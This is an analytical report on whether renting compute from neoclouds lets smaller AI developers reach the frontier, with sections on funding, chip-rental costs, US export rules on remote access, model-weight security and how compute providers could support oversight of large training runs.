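Reflection AI is the clearest test because it rents from a neocloud and has disclosed much of what it pays for computing. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in March 2024. It released its first model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026), Reflection first trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. It then used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

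At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, that cluster would need about 30 MW. Renting it for four weeks would cost about $25 million at CoreWeave's average price, or $58 million at the price in Nebius's new contracts. These estimates leave out the earlier training, failed experiments and salaries, but many startups could raise either amount.

In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in July and replaced in August (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). The replacement, GLM-5.3, is one of the two models that scored 32. Beam also trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection is competing mainly on cost. It says Beam can finish a reasoning task with a quarter to a third of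 the tokens that some rivals need.

Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300 chips at Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, under a contract that runs from July 2026 through 2029. The total would be $6.3 billion, but after the first three months either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Reflection has also agreed to pay Nebius more than $1 billion (Reuters, 2026, *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius*). SpaceX, the larger supplier, owns xAI, a rival lab. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and develops open models that compete with Reflection's.

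Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In March 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in the company and a plan to supply it with at least 1 GW of Vera Rubin systems, starting in 2027. Thinking Machines released its first model, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, in July. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) lists Inkling's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as 63.8%, compared with 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Poolside competes with both companies, but it used the highest available score for each model.

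Mistral, based in Paris, both rents and operates compute. CoreWeave was supplying it with Nvidia machines by April 2025. Two months later, Mistral announced its own cloud service, starting in France with 18,000 Nvidia chips that would need about 50 MW. Its trillion-parameter Large 4 scored 38 on an earlier version of the index. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind models from four Chinese companies.

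Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 on the October version of the index (Le Fil IA, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points*, 2026). Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The new version relies more on private questions, so public tests may have overstated the abilities of some of these models. Large 4 tied with Muse Spark Open from Meta, which has far more compute than Mistral, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West and is selling it to businesses that fear losing access to closed models (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026).

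Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two partners, is harder to judge. The founders said at the start that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it may be years before they release a model that outsiders can test. Google agreed in April 2025 to supply the company with TPUs. If Google is still its main supplier, the company depends on a single hyperscaler that also trains rival models.

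| Developer | Main known source of compute | Latest known result | Does it look independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | SpaceX and Nebius | Beam: about level with GLM-5.2 in its own tests | Doubtful, because its largest supplier owns xAI |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia, under a plan for 1 GW from 2027 | Inkling: 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1; leader 88.8% | Depends on Nvidia's terms |
| Mistral | CoreWeave and its own cloud | Large 4: 25 on the October index; leader 58 | Yes |
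| Safe Superintelligence | Google | No public model to compare | Doubtful, because Google is a rival |
| Poolside | CoreWeave was to supply chips in Texas; the deal ended | Laguna S 2.1: 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1; leader 88.8% | Less so since its August deal with Nvidia |

### What became of Poolside's Texas campus?

Poolside, which makes coding models, also tried to become an energy-first developer. In October 2025 it agreed with CoreWeave to develop Horizon, a 2 GW campus in the Permian Basin in Texas. CoreWeave would have leased a first phase of 250 MW for 15 years on a 568-acre site, according to *Poolside Pursues New Partners for Texas Data Center Following CoreWeave Deal Breakdown* (Young, 2026). The plan reversed the usual roles, with the AI lab providing land and power and the neocloud as its tenant.

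Five people told the Financial Times that the deal collapsed because Poolside could not get the first cluster running by CoreWeave's deadline (*Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*). CoreWeave said only that the companies had chosen different paths for strategic and timing reasons. Poolside also held talks with Google about 400 MW, but these had stopped by April 2026, and the campus still had no replacement for CoreWeave.

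The site had plenty of natural gas, but Poolside had little money for a project this size. It raised $500 million in 2024. The first 250 MW alone would have cost $3.5 billion, excluding computing hardware, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt. Poolside tried to raise another $2 billion, perhaps half of it from Nvidia. The talks stalled because investors doubted Poolside could train models as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The company then separated its infrastructure and model businesses, hoping to attract different investors to each.

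Poolside's model business did better. The company released Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026, less than nine weeks after it started training it. Laguna has 118 billion parameters but outscored the much larger Inkling on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On DeepSWE, a harder coding test, it scored 40.4%, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A month later, Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion to license the software Poolside uses to build models (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invested $1 billion in the remaining company. The founders stayed, and Poolside told investors that the deal was not an acquisition. Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, so little of that money will be spent on renting computers. Poolside remains in business, but some of its staff and know-how are going to Nvidia,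 a much larger company.

### OpenAI and Anthropic were already at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic were leading labs before neoclouds became large suppliers, so they do not count as new developers. Renting from more companies has made each less dependent on a single hyperscaler.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity grew almost tenfold in 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 GW, as the company added suppliers besides Microsoft. In August 2026 it also leased a planned 10 GW campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

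Neoclouds played a fairly small part in this change. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If its $22 billion commitment to CoreWeave covers five years, that is about $4.4 billion a year, or less than a tenth of the 2026 total. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft mainly by signing with other tech giants.

Anthropic has done much the same. In April 2026, it added CoreWeave as a supplier and also signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. It now pays SpaceX, which like Amazon and Google is not a neocloud, more in rent than it is likely to pay CoreWeave.

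#### What the Fluidstack plan adds

In November 2025 Anthropic announced it would spend $50 billion on data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. At $44 to $60 billion per gigawatt, including chips, that would pay for roughly 0.8 to 1.1 GW. Anthropic expected the first sites to start operating in 2026.

The plan gives Anthropic more say over where the buildings are, which chips they hold and how they connect. A lab that rents from a hyperscaler's ordinary cloud usually has to accept the hyperscaler's design and compete with its other customers for space. Fluidstack, the builder and operator, also has no frontier model of its own to favor.

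But Google is a shareholder in Anthropic and a guarantor for Fluidstack, so the new data centers could reduce Anthropic's reliance on Amazon and Microsoft more than its reliance on Google. The $50 billion is also less than a fifth of the minimum payments Anthropic has promised the three hyperscalers.

### xAI built its way in and now rents to rivals

xAI is the best recent example of a new lab reaching the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and its Grok 4 model led several public benchmarks when it came out in July 2025. xAI rented from Oracle until at least 2024, but it did most of its growing by building the two Colossus sites in Memphis.

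This route requires far more money than the smaller developers have. xAI raised $20 billion in a single round in January 2026, about five times what Reflection has raised in total. xAI also stayed at the top only briefly. In Poolside's July comparison, Grok 4.5 scored 54% on DeepSWE, 19 points behind the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the October index.

SpaceX has since become a major supplier of computing power to xAI's competitors. Anthropic alone rents more than half of the computing power that the two sites had at the end of 2025. Google has committed to pay about $30 billion by mid-2029, according to 杨's *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*, which describes SpaceX as making money from its chips while Musk struggles to take the lead in AI models. Reflection followed in June, but its $1.8 billion a year (Hürriyet Daily News, *SpaceX inks data center deal with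 startup Reflection AI*) is far less than Anthropic's $15 billion.

xAI could still catch up. It plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. If it also needed its tenants' chips for its next model, Reflection would have only three months to find another supplier.

### Why don't neoclouds train frontier models?

None of the models that Artificial Analysis named in its October results came from a neocloud. *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity* (Stevens, 2026) describes CoreWeave's expansion into networking, storage and software, but these mainly help other companies build and run models.

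A neocloud has chips, but customers have already reserved most of them. If CoreWeave kept 100 MW for its own research, it would give up about $1.1 billion a year at its average price and still have to pay for the machines. That would wipe out its operating profit, which recently ran at about $830 million a year. Its lenders, who rely on customers' rent, would probably be much less willing to finance research that might never earn anything.

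Neoclouds also lack data, researchers with experience of large training runs, and a product with enough users to pay for the next model, all of which labs take years to build up. The risk that customers will object to a supplier that competes with them seems a smaller obstacle, since Anthropic rents compute from Google and SpaceX even though both have rival models.

Nvidia is a more plausible new entrant than any neocloud. It already trains the Nemotron models, makes the chips and earns enough to pay for very large clusters. It also now has Poolside's software and may gain many of Poolside's staff. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July, below both Laguna and Inkling, which may be one reason Nvidia wanted the software.

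### Chinese developers and chips abroad

Moonshot, a Beijing company, is the closest challenger among smaller developers. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the October index, four points behind Google's best model and 12 behind the leader. An earlier version, Kimi K3, scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July, half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis tested on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0.

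Moonshot relies partly on rented Nvidia chips outside China. US export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries and use them remotely. ByteDance and Alibaba were reportedly training models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If compute alone determined the pace of its releases, a doubling would mean that chips abroad supply roughly half its compute. This estimate is crude because better training methods can also speed up a release and Moonshot could find more chips in China. But it suggests that renting abroad has mattered a great deal to a developer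 near the frontier.

Moonshot is a less clear example of what neoclouds can do, because many kinds of company operate data centers abroad, and a Chinese lab may rent from a local telecom company or a Chinese cloud. Moonshot's independence is also in doubt, since Alibaba, which trains the competing Qwen models, reported owning about 36% of it in 2024. Moonshot's success shows that a lab can come close to the leaders while renting much of its compute, but a new US rule on remote access may now close that route.

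### What does it cost to rent a way in?

Nebius's new contracts are priced at $25 million per megawatt a year. At that price, 100 MW costs $2.5 billion a year and 1 GW costs $25 billion. The table shows how long the money each smaller developer is known to have raised would last if it spent all of it on compute at that price.

| Developer | Money raised | Time it could rent 100 MW | Time it could rent 1 GW |
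|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Over $4 billion in total | 19 months | 58 days |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion by April 2025 | 14 months | 44 days |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion in July 2025 | 10 months | 29 days |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025 | 10 months | 29 days |
| Poolside | $500 million in 2024 | 2.4 months | 7 days |

Some of these companies have raised money at other times, so the figures for all but Reflection are minimums. The $11.5 billion in the table would rent a gigawatt for less than six months. At CoreWeave's average price of about $11 million per megawatt a year, it would last a little over a year, but a new customer would probably pay more because that average includes contracts signed when prices were lower. OpenAI had almost two gigawatts at the end of 2025.

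Reflection's rent to SpaceX shows how much compute a well-funded newcomer can get. The rent, $1.8 billion a year, would pay for 72 MW at Nebius's new price or about 160 MW at CoreWeave's average. That is 4% to 9% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Most neocloud customers commit for years, but Reflection can leave its SpaceX contract after a few months. A five-year contract for 100 MW at Nebius's price would cost $12.5 billion, and none of these developers could commit to that without expecting to earn or raise much more money. Reflection is also planning a 250 MW data center in South Korea. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping it would cost $11 billion, so partners would have to pay for most of it.

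Smaller rentals have mainly helped specialists. Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, will pay Boost Run, a small neocloud, $525.6 million over five years, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. At the same two prices, that is enough to rent only 4 to 10 MW. LlamaIndex, which rents from CoreWeave and owns no GPUs, adapts other developers' open-weight models to read documents. It uses about three-quarters of its computing to run models and a quarter to train them. Both companies can build useful products without training a frontier model.

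### Does renting lower the barrier?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that rented compute has produced new frontier developers. Both reached the frontier while owning almost none of their compute, so a lab does not have to build a data center first. Equipping a 100 MW site costs $5 to $6 billion, while renting one for three months would cost about $625 million at Nebius's new price. Renting also means a young company does not have to learn how to secure power, which Poolside did not manage in time. Reflection trained a 501-billion-parameter model within three years of its founding without building a site.

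Skeptics can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic had help that most newcomers lack. Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google did in Anthropic, so their suppliers had a stake in their success. A newcomer that pays market rent has to raise the money elsewhere, and it competes for chips with labs that can pay more. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply and the rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices in early 2026. Neoclouds rent much more compute to the leading labs than to newcomers, so they may be widening the gap between the two groups.

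Supporters of renting could answer that it is too soon to judge. Beam and Inkling are first models, and Reflection began renting from SpaceX only three months before it announced Beam. Laguna beat a model eight times its size, which shows that a good training method can make up for some missing compute. Moonshot has come much closer to the leaders than any of the Western newcomers, despite US limits on the chips it can buy.

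But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while chips provide roughly 30% more computing per dollar each year. To match that growth, Reflection would have to triple its spending every year, from $1.8 billion to about $5.5 billion and then $17 billion. A better method can help a small lab for a while, but a rival with 20 times the compute can adopt the same method or hire its developers, as Nvidia tried to do with Poolside.

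The evidence so far favors the skeptics. Renting means developers no longer need to own a data center, but the smaller ones cannot afford a frontier-scale cluster for long. Reflection's next model will be a fairer test than Beam because the company will have had the SpaceX machines for longer. If that model comes within a few points of the leaders, the case for renting will be much stronger.

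## What do these companies change for the oversight of AI development?

When AI developers rent compute, their suppliers hold records that the developers could keep private if they owned their data centers. Some researchers and lawmakers want governments to use those records to find out who is training very large AI models. The United States has begun to enforce its export rules on China partly through the companies that rent out chips.

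### What a provider knows without reading the data

A neocloud has to know who its customer is, at least to bill them and judge whether they can pay. It also knows how many chips of each type the customer has and for how long. It measures the chips' power use and monitors the network for faults. It can do all this without looking at the customer's code, training data or model.

A provider's records of how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, put an upper limit on the size of the customer's training runs. Researchers measure that size in operations (single additions or multiplications). An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days could do at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, or about 6 × 10^25 if the chips average 40% of their top speed. Several US proposals set a threshold of 10^26 operations.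 The provider would know that this customer could have passed the threshold, but not whether it did.

Power and network readings give some idea of what the machines are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. A service that answers users' questions is busier at some hours than others and sends more data out. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for users. These readings don't show whether the finished model is dangerous.

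### The proposal to identify customers and report large runs

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main proposal for overseeing AI development through compute providers. Providers would verify customers' identities, work out which jobs are AI training and add up the compute each customer uses. They would report any customer whose total passes a threshold, and the government could then check whether that customer had met its legal duties as an AI developer. If it had not, the government could tell the provider to cut off service. Banks have similar duties to identify customers and report suspicious payments.

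The proposal to supervise compute providers is attractive because there are far fewer of them than AI developers. Neoclouds weaken that advantage by adding providers. SemiAnalysis reviewed 84 providers in 2025, though only a handful could host a frontier training run.

US policy moved toward overseeing AI development through compute providers and then away from it. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs, and owners of very large clusters to report their location and power. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud providers, which Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* describes as a set of due diligence and reporting requirements. Providers would have had to verify foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before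 the department finalized the rule. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have made operators of large clusters check customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model.

The European Union put the reporting duty on developers rather than cloud providers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. This also covers a lab such as xAI that trains on its own machines, which a rule for cloud providers would not. But the regulator then relies on what the developer reports, and a provider's records would be a useful check on that.

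In the United States, customer checks have survived mainly in export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the recipient screens its users to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would bring remote use of controlled chips directly under export law. It had not become law by early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it as pending.

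### Who sees what in a chain of suppliers

The customer is easy to identify when a lab rents directly from one company, but harder to identify at a site like Vineland, New Jersey, where DataOne is the landlord, Nebius owns the chips and Microsoft rents them. The table includes a hypothetical step in which Microsoft passes some of the machines on to an AI lab.

| Party | What it can see | What it may not know |
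|---|---|---|
| DataOne | Its tenant's name and the building's power use | Who uses the chips |
| Nebius | Number and type of chips, hours of use, network traffic | Which of Microsoft's customers or products the chips serve |
| Microsoft | The lab's name and the machines assigned to it | How much the lab rents elsewhere |
| The lab | The model and the total compute used to train it | Who owns some of the machines |

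If the law required only Nebius to identify its customer, Nebius would report Microsoft, and the government would learn little about who uses the machines. It makes more sense to require Microsoft to name the final user, because Microsoft assigns the machines. Nebius could confirm the number of chips, and DataOne's electricity records could reveal a large error in that number.

Even good reports from Microsoft would miss the training a lab does with other providers. A lab could do the first stage of training on Microsoft's machines and the reinforcement learning at CoreWeave, and stay under the threshold at both. Someone would have to add up the reports for each developer, so every provider would have to identify the developer in the same way, even when a subsidiary signs the contract.

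Such a system would add little to what governments know about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose largest contracts are public. It would be more useful for finding unknown developers or checking the statements of known ones. It would also collect commercial secrets, since the size and timing of a training run can reveal when a new model is due. SpaceX can already learn a good deal about its rival Anthropic this way.

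### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent abroad many chips that it could not buy. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since 2023, sellers of advanced chips had needed a license to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The department confirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

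The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It applies to advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Anyone who exports these chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license. A data center's owner or operator also needs one if it starts serving such a customer after the chips have arrived. Officials will decide on applications case by case. Because the rule covers the movement and use of chips abroad, it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting machines inside the United States.

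#### How much computing is "significant"?

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Only about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or less than three racks, are needed to reach it.

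A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of top speed, it would need about ten years to do 10^26 operations. Renting it costs less than $18 million a year at the 2026 market price. The rule will therefore affect many small contracts as well as clusters that could train a leading model.

The threshold covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a unified whole. Suppose a neocloud rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Norway and 300 in Finland. Neither site passes the threshold alone, but together they do if they are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they supply to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

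#### What a neocloud has to check

The neocloud first has to check who owns the customer, because a company registered in Singapore may have a Chinese parent. The government expects "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership and control. The neocloud also has to ask who the customer is renting for, since the rule covers indirect access through a reseller. It then has to add up what it supplies to these companies across its linked sites, and keep checking, because a customer can change owners or start using the machines differently.

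The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is very likely, so a neocloud cannot protect itself by avoiding awkward questions. It also has to know something about the customer's work to use the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop.

Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of rentals made before the rule "contestable", so providers may also dispute those claims.

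The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. CoreWeave, which has contracted capacity in Indonesia, could use this exemption, while Nebius, based in Amsterdam, could not. The rule may therefore favor American neoclouds even where no Chinese customer is involved.

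#### Early effects

Some sellers of Nvidia chips have gone further than the rule by telling neoclouds they would not supply GPUs if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC. Neoclouds depend so heavily on Nvidia's chips that a refusal like this may change their behavior sooner than a license review would.

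AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule. That is about a tenth of CoreWeave's backlog, so the rule is already costing some providers substantial business. It will also hurt Chinese developers such as Moonshot that rent compute abroad. But customer checks do nothing about chips already smuggled into China. Nanos and colleagues put these at more than 1.5 GW, not far below CoreWeave's total active power in September.

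The rule is a narrow tool for overseeing AI development. It applies according to where a customer's parent company is based and doesn't address the safety of the model, so an American lab can rent a gigawatt without triggering it. Still, neoclouds now have to identify the real customer and total its computing power, both of which would also be necessary in a system for reporting large training runs.

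### Are model weights safe on rented machines?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards and without paying for its training. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), US data centers attract foreign adversaries because they hold valuable data and controlled chips, and because attackers can manipulate the systems that run the buildings. At a rented site, the lab has to trust the neocloud's administrators and the landlord's technicians as well as its own staff.

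Encrypting stored model weights protects them only until the lab uses them, because chips normally work on unencrypted numbers. Anyone who controls the server then may be able to copy the weights. Recent Nvidia GPUs offer "confidential computing", which is designed to keep data unreadable to the server's operator even during use, but this does not help if an attacker has stolen a lab employee's login. Renting a whole site removes the risk from other customers on the same machines, which is one advantage of the clusters Fluidstack is building for Anthropic.

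Limiting outgoing traffic also helps protect model weights from theft. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill about a terabyte if each takes one byte. A thief could copy that in 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, which gives the operator time to notice. Such a limit suits a training site better than a site that must send answers to millions of users.

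The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of closed models' weights and set baseline security requirements for some authorized data centers abroad (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The government never enforced it, and a November 2026 rule withdrew most of it, including the control on weights.

That leaves mostly voluntary standards and whatever the lab writes into its contract. Many business customers ask for SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls, or ISO 27001, an international certificate for managing information security. Both show that a provider has sensible procedures, but neither tests whether it could withstand a foreign intelligence service. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues proposed a more demanding scale with five levels, from stopping amateurs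 to stopping the most capable states. They thought the top level would take years to reach.

There is little public evidence of where neoclouds fall on that scale. SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX review includes security among its criteria, but does not assess it specifically for frontier labs. A good rating for CoreWeave or Nebius offers some reassurance about common attacks, but does not prove that either could stop a determined government from stealing a frontier model.

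### Slowing down with more developers or more suppliers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed US legislation that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training runs. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that that delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which supports the case for rules that bind every lab.

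If neoclouds create new frontier developers, such rules become harder to agree on and enforce. Going from five developers to ten raises the number of rival pairs from 10 to 45. A law could bind all the American developers at once, but an international agreement could not, and a developer slightly behind the leaders would gain the most by continuing while the leaders waited. Many of the newer developers also publish their models' weights. Once a model is public, no evaluator or waiting period can control how other people use it.

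If neoclouds mainly serve the labs that already lead, there will still be few developers to oversee, but their computing will be spread across more places. Anthropic uses at least six suppliers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, SpaceX and Fluidstack. A government that blocked one of its training runs would have to make sure the work did not restart at another supplier. Few sites could host a run that needs most of a gigawatt campus, and all of them are visible in satellite images. Reinforcement learning and smaller experiments would be easier to move.

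More suppliers can also make cheating riskier, because each one has its own records. Any one of six companies renting computers to a lab could report a hidden training run, whereas a lab that trains in its own building can hide a run from everyone except its staff and the power company. Having more suppliers could therefore help enforcement if they all had to report to the same authority, but would hinder it if they did not.

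Rental contracts make slowing down more expensive. If Anthropic's $70.7 billion of obligations for the year after September 2026 fall due evenly, it will owe $12 to $17 billion over a wait of 60 to 90 days, though not all of that is for compute. During the wait Amodei proposes, the lab could still use the machines to serve customers or do other research. A lab with take-or-pay contracts would find a longer or broader halt much harder to afford.

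Critics of these proposals worry more about the power of the companies that would remain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. On this view, a company such as Mistral, renting compute from a neocloud, gives customers another choice and keeps a few executives from deciding what AI will do and who may use it. Testing and reporting cost a small company a larger share of its income, so strict rules could reduce that competition.

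A high threshold for training compute would exempt most small developers at first, but if it stayed fixed, it would cover more of them as chips improve. Cohere's contract with Boost Run may pay for as many as 3,500 GB300s, enough to do 10^26 operations in roughly a year of continuous training at 40% of peak speed. Lawmakers who want to oversee the leading developers without burdening companies of Cohere's size would have to raise the threshold regularly or tie it to the largest current models.
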